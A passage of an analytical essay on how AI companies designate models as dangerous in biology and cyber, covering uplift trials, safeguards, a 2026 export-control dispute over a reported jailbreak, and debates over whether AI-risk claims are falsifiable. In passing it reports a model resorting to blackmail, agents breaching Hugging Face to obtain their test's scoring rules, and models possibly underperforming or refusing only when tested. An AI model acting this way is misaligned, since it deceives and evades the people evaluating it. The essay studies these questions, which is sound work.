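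The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI programs that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy without the classifiers. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so copying out the weights would take a long time because they are so large.

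The most cited result in the test report is that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet when planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric, and the average scores were 63 percent with Opus 4 and 25 percent with only the internet.

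This ratio compares marks for written plans. It does not mean that people with Opus 4 were 2.53 times as likely to succeed in making a weapon. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

Besides the fivefold line that Ho and Berg had found unclear, Anthropic had set a lower one, under which a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The result was on the acceptable side, but Anthropic considered it "sufficiently close" that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards. A critic could say that Anthropic made its standard more cautious after seeing the result. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the trial was too small to show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8. It reported both averages with a margin of 13 points. If that margin is a standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores varied, and each group had eight people, a rough calculation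 puts the true ratio between about 1.7 and 3.7.

Anthropic's other biological tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's line for concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Above 2.8 times the internet-only score | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Above 80% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 80%; below 50% is reassuring | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists' average of 22.1% | Above the line |
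| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of questions | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' checks | A workable design that gets past several checks | No design both worked and got past the checks |

The 83 percent was the model's best score in five attempts. Opus 4 also beat the virologists, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released without the stronger safeguards. On the questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned Opus 4 over three days, saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but they also found errors that would have stopped many attackers.

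In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, an article for TIME, Perrigo quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who said the company's modeling suggested that someone might be able to make "something like COVID" with the model's help. Kaplan also said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Both statements are consistent with the test report, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different idea of what Anthropic had found.

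### OpenAI and Google

On June 18, 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability, which its safety policy defines as the ability to meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI did not think it "acceptable to wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. NetChoice had taken nearly the opposite position on Senate Bill 1047. OpenAI also admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

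In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It reasoned that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several improvements could together carry a model over the threshold even if each looked minor. This is a sensible way to handle a baseline that rises with each release, but it means that no single test result explains why OpenAI made the designation then rather than in April, when it released o3.

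The test results were mixed here too. On one set of virology questions, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions from SecureBio that require a thorough search of the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with a version that had no safeguards. They thought it would particularly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could set back even semi-experienced people by months. The experts did worry about a resourceful novice who kept trying, but their findings were stronger for trained people than for novices, the group the High threshold concerns.

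For this model, OpenAI had no equivalent of Anthropic's planning trial. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited only Anthropic with such a trial.

Google made a similar but more tentative call when it published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on August 1. The Decoder reported that the model may have reached the "early warning alert threshold" for helping attackers with few resources develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google had judged that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not cross its threshold for uplift, according to the AI Agent Index, a database at MIT. Also in August, OpenAI applied the High designation to the reasoning version of GPT-5 and repeated that it had no definitive evidence.

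### Approval and complaints from those who favor precaution

Nikki Teran of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to wait for proof. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she listed designating a model "even without definitive evidence of risk" among the practices that other developers should copy. She reserved judgment on whether the safeguards would work. OpenAI's research had suggested that making a weapon would take weeks or months of questions, which would give the company time to notice a pattern. Teran asked how quickly it would detect someone, and how it would decide which researchers should get fuller access.

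*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, by the blogger behind AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued that the designation came late. It agreed that the agent might help novices but said OpenAI had not ruled this out for o3 either. OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 gave no meaningful help, despite the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test. The post also said that it was very unclear which test results would worry OpenAI, and that the company's security standard was so vague that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Skeptics usually make that criticism of claims that AI is dangerous, but here a blogger who takes the danger seriously made it of a company's claim to have controlled the danger.

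The post credited OpenAI with testing its safeguards. OpenAI reported that training the model to refuse prevented bad answers to 88 percent of the dangerous requests in one set and 97 percent in another, and that a separate monitor scored 84 percent on a third. The blogger doubted that these safeguards would stop a sophisticated user, who could keep looking for gaps and open a new account after a ban.

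Anthropic also faced criticism over its safety promises. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day Opus 4 launched, stressed that such company policies are voluntary. Perrigo pointed out that Anthropic judges its own compliance and could change its policy at will. According to Transformer, Anthropic had committed to define AI Safety Level 4 by the time its models reached Level 3, but had still not officially done so in early 2026.

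The independent researchers Ho and Berg concluded that the companies' tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still supported Anthropic's precaution because the tests made the danger plausible and hard to rule out. They also noted that OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but that nobody knew how it would have performed in Anthropic's planning trial. A designation can therefore depend on which company tested a model and how thoroughly, as well as on what the model can do.

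David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer in early 2026 that most of the things people should do to reduce biological risk "have nothing to do with AI". Steph Batalis agreed. The United States did not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, so she pointed out that an attacker would not necessarily need an AI model to evade the checks. Neither argued against safeguards on models, and Manheim suggested leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data. But on their account, even a well-founded designation by a company deals with only a small part of the problem.

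### Evidence of danger, or a policy choice?

Skeptics had less reason to attack the designations than they had to attack the previous year's laws. Lofgren, Casado and NetChoice had demanded evidence before governments acted, and a company that adds filters to its own product does not restrict other companies' products. The skeptics' objection would apply if a legislator cited the filters as proof that a law was needed.

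Accusations of self-interest had been common since Andreessen made one in 2023. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of scaring people to capture regulators, though he was replying to an essay by one of its founders, not to the Opus 4 safeguards.

A company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to publish the critical failures in every participant's plan, or to say that it might later remove the safeguards, although a warning that a model is dangerously capable can also advertise it. Regulatory capture is harder to rule out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with AI executives from Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter in June 2026 that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards. Leading companies might want safeguards that smaller rivals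 would struggle to afford, but people who sincerely feared an attack would sign the same letter.

One argument for treating a designation as evidence is that a company would not adopt the accompanying safeguards unless it believed in the danger, because they take computing power, block some legitimate questions and annoy customers. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic "really don't want to impact customers". In a post quoted in *GPT Agent is standing by*, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that some people think biorisk "is not real" and models offer only what a search engine would find. Fortune (2025) reported that Barak could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

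A designation is weaker evidence of danger the more often the company would make one for a harmless model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would make the designation for 90 percent of dangerous models and 60 percent of harmless ones. The designation would then be 1.5 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a harmless one, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 20 percent should raise it to about 27 percent. If Anthropic would make the designation for only 10 percent of harmless models, the ratio would be 9, and the same person should raise the estimate to about 69 percent.

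Anthropic's own account suggests that the ratio is closer to the lower figure. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began preparing the safeguards in anticipation of later models, when Sonnet 3.7 did not need them. It also said that launching early let it practice and refine the safeguards before it needed them. Those are good reasons to act even if Opus 4 was harmless. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 without the safeguards, after people using Sonnet 4 in the planning trial scored only 1.70 times as high as those with the internet.

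Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. Anthropic published most of the biological test results behind its decision. Someone who has already taken the 2.53 and the other results into account learns from the designation only what the company knew and didn't publish, or how its staff judged the same numbers. The designation should therefore change their view much less than it changes the view of someone who has seen only the headline.

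Whether the designation was good policy is a separate question. A person may think the danger unlikely and still support safeguards that cost little and would prevent a very bad outcome, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. How good the decision was then depends on the cost of the safeguards and the size of the possible harm. Ho and Berg approved of the decision without thinking the evidence was strong, and those positions are consistent.

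### From "cannot rule out" to "demonstrated capabilities"

In September 2025 Anthropic answered its doubters in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* The company accepted that written trials are imperfect proxies for real attacks and said that its own staff debated the size of the risk. It also disclosed a 2024 laboratory trial with only eight participants, in which people with Claude did no better than people with the internet. Both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many believed.

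That reading is possible, but the protocols were fairly basic, and Anthropic acknowledged that eight people could not provide strong evidence either way. If novices can do such work unaided, the result is also a reason to think a chatbot adds little.

Anthropic said it was helping to pay for a larger laboratory study, whose results would be "important to informing our assessment of risk". This was probably the trial that Active Site published in February 2026. Around then, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and described its Level 3 safeguards as "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", according to Transformer. Within nine months the company had gone from saying it could not rule out the danger to saying the model had demonstrated the relevant abilities, although the largest laboratory trial had just produced a null result.

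The change is less contradictory than it looks. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and Opus 4.6 was newer. "Demonstrated" also appears to refer to what the model could do in Anthropic's tests, since no published trial had shown novices doing better in a laboratory with its help. Anthropic repeated from its Opus 4 report that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". So it had become more confident about the model's abilities but was still unsure how much they would help an attacker. Anthropic has not yet provided the evidence of laboratory uplift that skeptics ask for, and the new wording makes this easy to miss. Later that month it rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that defines its safety levels.

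Transformer took the companies' new language as a sign that they had "rapidly changed their tune" within a year. OpenAI's language on biology had changed less. In December 2025 it described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices create severe biological harm, the phrase it had used in July for the models that preceded ChatGPT agent. Its models had improved in the meantime, so either the threshold is further away than OpenAI thought in July or the phrase is not based on a precise measurement.

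In cybersecurity OpenAI went further. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) treated that model as High in cyber as a precaution. In August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Less than a month later, *Path to Astra* (September 1) named Astra the company's first model at that level. Companies can test cyber abilities more directly than biological ones because a model can attack a simulated network without hurting anyone, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face seven weeks earlier. No comparable evidence supported the biological designations.

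### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government imposed a restriction of its own. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but has safeguards that block or redirect sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. On June 12 the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

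The government had ordered only a partial ban, but Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality. The department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a vetted set of American organizations.

The evidence was a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The government said that a trusted partner had found it, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The company had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, already known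 flaws. It argued that the same standard could halt every new model in the industry. Anthropic also called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).

Anthropic had restricted its own model without proof and was now asking the government for better proof. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because withdrawing a model is far more burdensome than adding filters to it and so fairly calls for stronger evidence. Anthropic had also written in May 2025 that it expected people to find new jailbreaks, and that its Level 3 safeguards did not aim to stop those that work only in limited cases, so it did not invent its 2026 position after the event. But it had also said publicly in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, and officials who believed this had some reason to act quickly on a report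 that the safeguards of a closely related model had failed.

Outsiders can't judge who was right. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but neither he nor Anthropic said what technical changes, if any, had reduced those risks. Zafar wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) that the department never explained the controls. Politics may also have played a part. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was fighting it in court.

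Some critics said that the shutdown had given Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, NDTV Profit reported. They objected to the effects of restricting American models, so a more convincing jailbreak would not have answered them. OpenAI, which had agreed to a similar government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, said such oversight "should not become the long-term default". In Britain, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, said the pause had affected British customers and raised the question of how much the country should depend on foreign technology.

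People who had opposed Senate Bill 1047 for lack of evidence had a stronger case against this order. The bill would have imposed tests and precautions, while the order took two models away from their users because of a finding that only the government and a few companies could examine. Anyone who opposed the bill for that reason but accepted the order would have to explain why the government needed less evidence in 2026.

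## Are the claims of risk unfalsifiable?

Outsiders could not check the finding behind the Claude Fable 5 order because the government never published it. Skeptics have a deeper complaint, that no finding, published or not, could count against many warnings of AI risk. Andreessen raised this as a series of questions in 2023. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make the fullest version of the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human jobs, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world.

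### The charge at its strongest

Barnett and colleagues were responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will develop goals very different from human ones. Once these systems are more powerful than people, they say, the systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore concerns loss of control over AI, not its use by terrorists or criminals.

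Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals make predictions that people can test on today's weaker systems. They call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". They consider it unreasonable to insist on seeing a hostile superintelligence first.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite six cases from existing systems, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and say these look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares regard friendly behavior as weak evidence, because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett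 and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about the dangers of AI long before today's language models existed. Barnett and colleagues also complain that the two did not foresee these models or how easily developers would make them friendly, and then said that their theory had been compatible with the new evidence all along.

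Barnett and colleagues make a serious criticism of how Yudkowsky and Soares handle evidence, but it works less well against the theory itself. If everyday friendliness counts against the theory, the theory predicts something about today's systems, and the right complaint is that it is probably false. Barnett and colleagues also excuse some evidence. They accept that models behave in alien ways when given strange inputs designed to trip them up, but think this reveals little about future systems. And since models learn from human writing, almost anything harmful they do will resemble something people do, so "human drives" can explain about as much harmful behavior as "alien drives".

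### What readers replied

Someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers argued over it for months. One reader said that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic because the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. In this reader's view, if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a later system will do it. The reader also complained that when researchers do produce such behavior in an experiment, people dismiss the experiment as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the behavior is possible.

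A claim can be hard to test and still be true, because testing depends on the available tools and on which experiments are safe, and neither affects whether the claim is true. But people who defend a claim of risk on these grounds can't then present each new incident as confirmation, because an observation supports a claim only if its absence would have counted at least slightly against it.

Another reader thought that alien goals didn't matter, because a human with overwhelming power would also be dangerous simply by wanting different things from everyone else. In this reader's view, critics should answer that stronger argument. Someone objected that this would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. When different people defend different versions of a warning, it can go unrefuted even if everyone argues in good faith.

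Some people praise Yudkowsky for predicting how models would misbehave, but one commenter pointed out that researchers had described similar failures decades ago. In a 1998 paper, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving toward a target but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles. A correct prediction is weak evidence for a theory if most experts would have made it without the theory. In the dispute over misuse, both sides expect models to get better at biology questions each year, so those improvements do little to support either side.

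### How much carries over to misuse

Barnett and colleagues' charge of unfalsifiability applies only partly to warnings about biological and cyber misuse. These warnings don't depend on a theory of what goals an AI will develop, because some people already want to commit attacks. They also include predictions about what will happen before a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people will get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, so earlier successes will prove little. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through many intermediate stages, including ones where, like Microsoft, it is hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

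Misuse clearly has intermediate stages, whoever is right about superintelligence. If chatbots could soon help an amateur cause a pandemic, one would expect novices to start succeeding at harmless laboratory work with a chatbot's help, and police to uncover plots in which a chatbot gave real assistance. If either failed to happen, that would count against the warning.

Barnett and colleagues write that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing AI systems. Cyber misuse has such a precedent, since Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used Claude for spying two months before the essay appeared. The biological attacks on record did not involve AI, so they are not precedents for biological misuse of it.

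Whether a claim of risk is falsifiable depends largely on its wording. The February 2026 trial counted against the claim that mid-2025 models greatly help novices in the laboratory. The claim that models will give such help by 2028 is also falsifiable, though it can't be shown false until then. But no result could falsify the claim that some later model might help somebody.

### Tests that reassure when a model fails

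Righetti described one-directional tests, in which a failure reassures people but a pass settles little. Such tests favor the skeptics, even though they can look rigged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of dangerous models pass a written test and 50 percent of harmless ones do too. Someone who put the chance of danger at 20 percent before the test should raise it to about 32 percent after a pass and lower it to about 2 percent after a failure. A failure would nearly refute the claim that the model is dangerous, but a pass would leave it far from proven.

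The near-perfect scores that Ho and Berg found suggest that almost every model passes the current tests. If 99 percent of harmless models pass a test, a new model will almost never fail it, so the test can hardly reassure anyone. The warning is still falsifiable in principle, but nobody will have a working way to falsify it until researchers build a harder test.

Proponents of precaution can make their claims more falsifiable by saying which harder test they would accept as reassuring, and by accepting unwelcome results, as Righetti did after the February trial. Those who treat every failed test as a sign that the test was too hard or the model too old are open to the charge that their claims are unfalsifiable.

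### What would refute "cannot rule out"?

When a company says it cannot rule out a danger, it is describing its own evidence. The statement is true of any capable model that nobody has tested thoroughly, and only convincing evidence of safety would make it false.

Evidence of safety is expensive when the feared event is rare. If none of the 77 novices with AI in the February trial had completed the core tasks, the true success rate could still have been nearly 4 percent by the usual 95 percent standard. To show that fewer than 1 novice in 1,000 would succeed, researchers would need about 3,000 novices and no successes. At the February trial's cost per person, a trial that size would cost about $37 million, and the result would apply only to the models it tested.

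A company can make a claim of risk testable by saying in advance what result would rule the danger out. Anthropic partly did this by setting a threshold of 2.8 in its 2025 planning trial. Claude Sonnet 4 scored well below the threshold and was released without the stronger safeguards, so a reassuring result was possible. Claude Opus 4 also scored below it, but Anthropic still applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. That decision would have been easier to check if Anthropic had said beforehand how far below the threshold a model had to score to rule the danger out.

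So far the companies' doubts have tended to resolve toward greater risk, as with Claude's "demonstrated capabilities" in biology and GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating in cyber. No company appears to have withdrawn a precautionary designation after further testing. One would expect this if models keep improving, but also if no result could satisfy the company.

### Models that can recognize a test

A low score is less reassuring if the model can detect when it is being tested. For example, training might produce a model that gives worse answers when its instructions look like an evaluation, or one that refuses dangerous requests in tests but complies with them in ordinary use.

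The idea that models hide what they can do during tests is not far-fetched. According to METR, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to get their test's scoring rules, so they were evidently responding to the fact that it was a test. But they were presumably trying to score higher, so the breach is not evidence that models hide what they can do.

Someone could dismiss every reassuring result by saying the model may have hidden abilities, which would make the claim of risk unfalsifiable. Testers can instead look for specific evidence of hidden ability. They can train the model on a few examples of the task. A little training should often bring out an ability the model already has, while a model that lacks it will need much more. They can also make the test look like ordinary use. In the February trial, the models answered novices' questions over eight weeks, which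 is harder to distinguish from normal use than a list of exam questions. If the scores stay low after checks like these, a proponent who still blames hidden ability should say what other check would settle the question.

A model's ability to recognize a test may matter more for safeguards. The refusal rates that OpenAI reported for its ChatGPT agent would be higher than in actual use if the model refused more often when it seemed to be in a test. Classifiers that run separately from the model don't depend on its behavior in the same way.

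### What a quiet record shows

Skeptics can say that the lack of AI-enabled biological attacks up to early 2026 shows that the risk was small, and proponents of precaution can say that the safeguards worked. A third explanation is that the models of that period weren't capable enough to make such attacks more likely.

The record does little to decide between these explanations, because attacks are rare even when nothing prevents them. If there were a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled biological attack each year without good safeguards, which most people would find alarming, three years would still pass without one about 73 percent of the time. Someone who began by thinking this danger and no danger equally likely should, after three years without an attack, put the probability of no danger at only about 58 percent. If safeguards cut the yearly chance to 1 percent, three years without an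 attack would be 97 percent likely, so the record would hardly help to distinguish good safeguards from the absence of any danger.

Anthropic introduced its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, so they can't explain the absence of biological attacks before then. Openly released models provide better evidence, because anyone can remove their safeguards. If open models become as capable as the ones companies now guard, and years pass without even a serious attempt to use them for a biological attack, it will be hard to argue that safeguards prevented one.

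The companies could also publish how many users they have banned for what looked like real attempts to make a weapon. A large number would suggest that the safeguards matter, and a number near zero would suggest that few people are trying. The count would need careful checking, since a virologist's ordinary question can trigger the same filter as an attacker's.

### Have the companies cried wolf?

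Casado and others complain instead that the warnings have already proved wrong. Their favorite example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text on a large scale. It released the full version later that year.

The complaint that past warnings were false alarms doesn't fit well with the charge that such warnings are unfalsifiable, because a warning can be shown to be false only if it can be tested. Skeptics can consistently say that some warnings have failed and that others can't be tested, but they can't say both about the same warning.

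The lack of serious harm from GPT-2 counts against people who predicted it. It counts less against OpenAI's decision to release the model in stages, because the company was uncertain and wanted time to look for misuse, and finding little was one possible result. The case against OpenAI would be stronger if it had kept treating GPT-2 as dangerous afterward. The episode is only weak evidence about pathogens or software flaws, because the feared harm was deceptive text.

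The complaint can also be premature. Marcus made it about Claude Mythos Preview, but took the model more seriously after the Hugging Face breach. Predictions about AI have been wrong in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in their guide to AI as Normal Technology that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialized, while the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users' mental health surprised most observers.

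Still, false alarms do harm, because when a company warns about every new model, the public can't tell which warnings to take seriously. Warnings would be more useful if the people who issue them said what they expected to happen and by when, and admitted when it didn't happen.

### The same test for Narayanan and Kapoor

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI calls for drastic policies, say that a new breakthrough should not make readers doubt their view. This follows from their claim that the effects of AI will arrive slowly even if its abilities improve fast, though it sounds like a way to avoid being proved wrong. They applied the same rule to disappointing models, which might have helped their case. They therefore did not count only the evidence that suited them, which is what Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing.

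Other passages leave them more open to the charge of unfalsifiability. They call their thesis a very weak claim and say that it strikes many readers as "almost tautological". They also say that people won't necessarily know whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence, even afterward. They admit that each side seems to grow more certain as more evidence comes out about how fast people are adopting AI, a question central to their view.

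Narayanan and Kapoor did name one development, AI that improves itself, that would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. They have continued to follow it, and *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes one from August 2026 entitled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

Their claims that are easiest to check are two predictions in the original 2025 essay. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that computers dominate chess because speed matters so much there. They thought forecasting left little room for improvement, because much of the future is unpredictable and trained people are already near the limit.

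### How the forecasting prediction has fared

The gap between AI and the best human forecasters has nearly closed. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. It says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

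On September 5, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A single season's result could be due to luck, and the prediction was specifically about teams.

Wilson (2026) reports a closer test in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a match on Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer 2026 gap about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

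Some of the AI systems' apparent forecasting skill may come from copying market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, though the company sells human superforecasts and so has an interest in the matter. A later analysis, *The copier line*, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. It found that 442 were significantly worse and, after allowing for the number of comparisons, none were significantly better.

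The prediction has therefore narrowly survived so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic's 2026 post, declared both predictions "already being falsified" and cited a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027. AI reached parity on ForecastBench about a year earlier than projected. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform people, and parity does not contradict that. A clear lead for the bots over several seasons would, although they haven't said how large a lead would be meaningful.

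Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a limit on forecasting accuracy that is hard to locate. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that Metaculus professionals beat a constant guess of 50 percent by 0.13 on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. In sports, prediction markets beat it by only 0.04. So skilled people can predict a good deal about politics, but we can't tell from this how much more a better forecaster could predict. If AI scores level off near the human level for years, that will support their explanation.

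One doubter has already changed his view. Robert de Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters were now close to human performance, a year after writing that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. He works with an AI forecasting company.

### How the persuasion prediction has fared

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages about it with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

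| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a chat about a neutral topic. None of the 275 individual human persuaders in the first two studies did clearly better than the AI. The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

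This result is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because they had singled out human slowness as the reason machines dominate chess. Speed matters more in written persuasion than they expected. But changing someone's opinion of a policy is not the same as persuading them to act against their own interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction.

Another study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted this kind of test. Their 2025 essay, as quoted in the critic's post, discussed an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. They objected that people often donate voluntarily. Because they raised this objection before the new result existed, they can dismiss that result without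 changing their standard of evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is very hard to test. No responsible researcher would let an AI try to talk volunteers into something dangerous, just as none would ask novices to make a deadly virus. A proxy task might work, such as persuading people to accept a plainly bad financial deal with small sums at stake, but Narayanan and Kapoor haven't said whether they would accept one. The critic also cites suicides that people have linked to chatbots, but those cases don't show how an AI compares with a trained human manipulator.

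Another problem is deciding who counts as the human side. The critic objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who are using AI, so any improvement in the technology helps the people too. Their guide does say that advances in AI could improve both sides. If people with access to an AI forecaster count as the human side, AI can hardly beat them, because they can match it by copying its answers. The prediction itself mentions only people with "simple automated tools", which makes it easier to test, but it is unclear whether a chatbot is a simple tool.

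Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have replied to the 2026 results on forecasting or persuasion. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan repeated the broader thesis that there are many bottlenecks between better AI and its effects, which will take decades. Both predictions could fail without refuting that thesis, because the guide defines it as a view of how technology affects society, not a forecast of any specific impact.

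## Do experts update when the evidence they named arrives?

Narayanan and Kapoor said what they expected of AI, but not how much they would change their minds if it didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked experts to estimate the probability of a disaster, and then what that probability would be if a particular finding came in. If the finding does come in, anyone can compare the expert's new estimate with the one they gave in advance for that case.

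### What experts said would raise the risk

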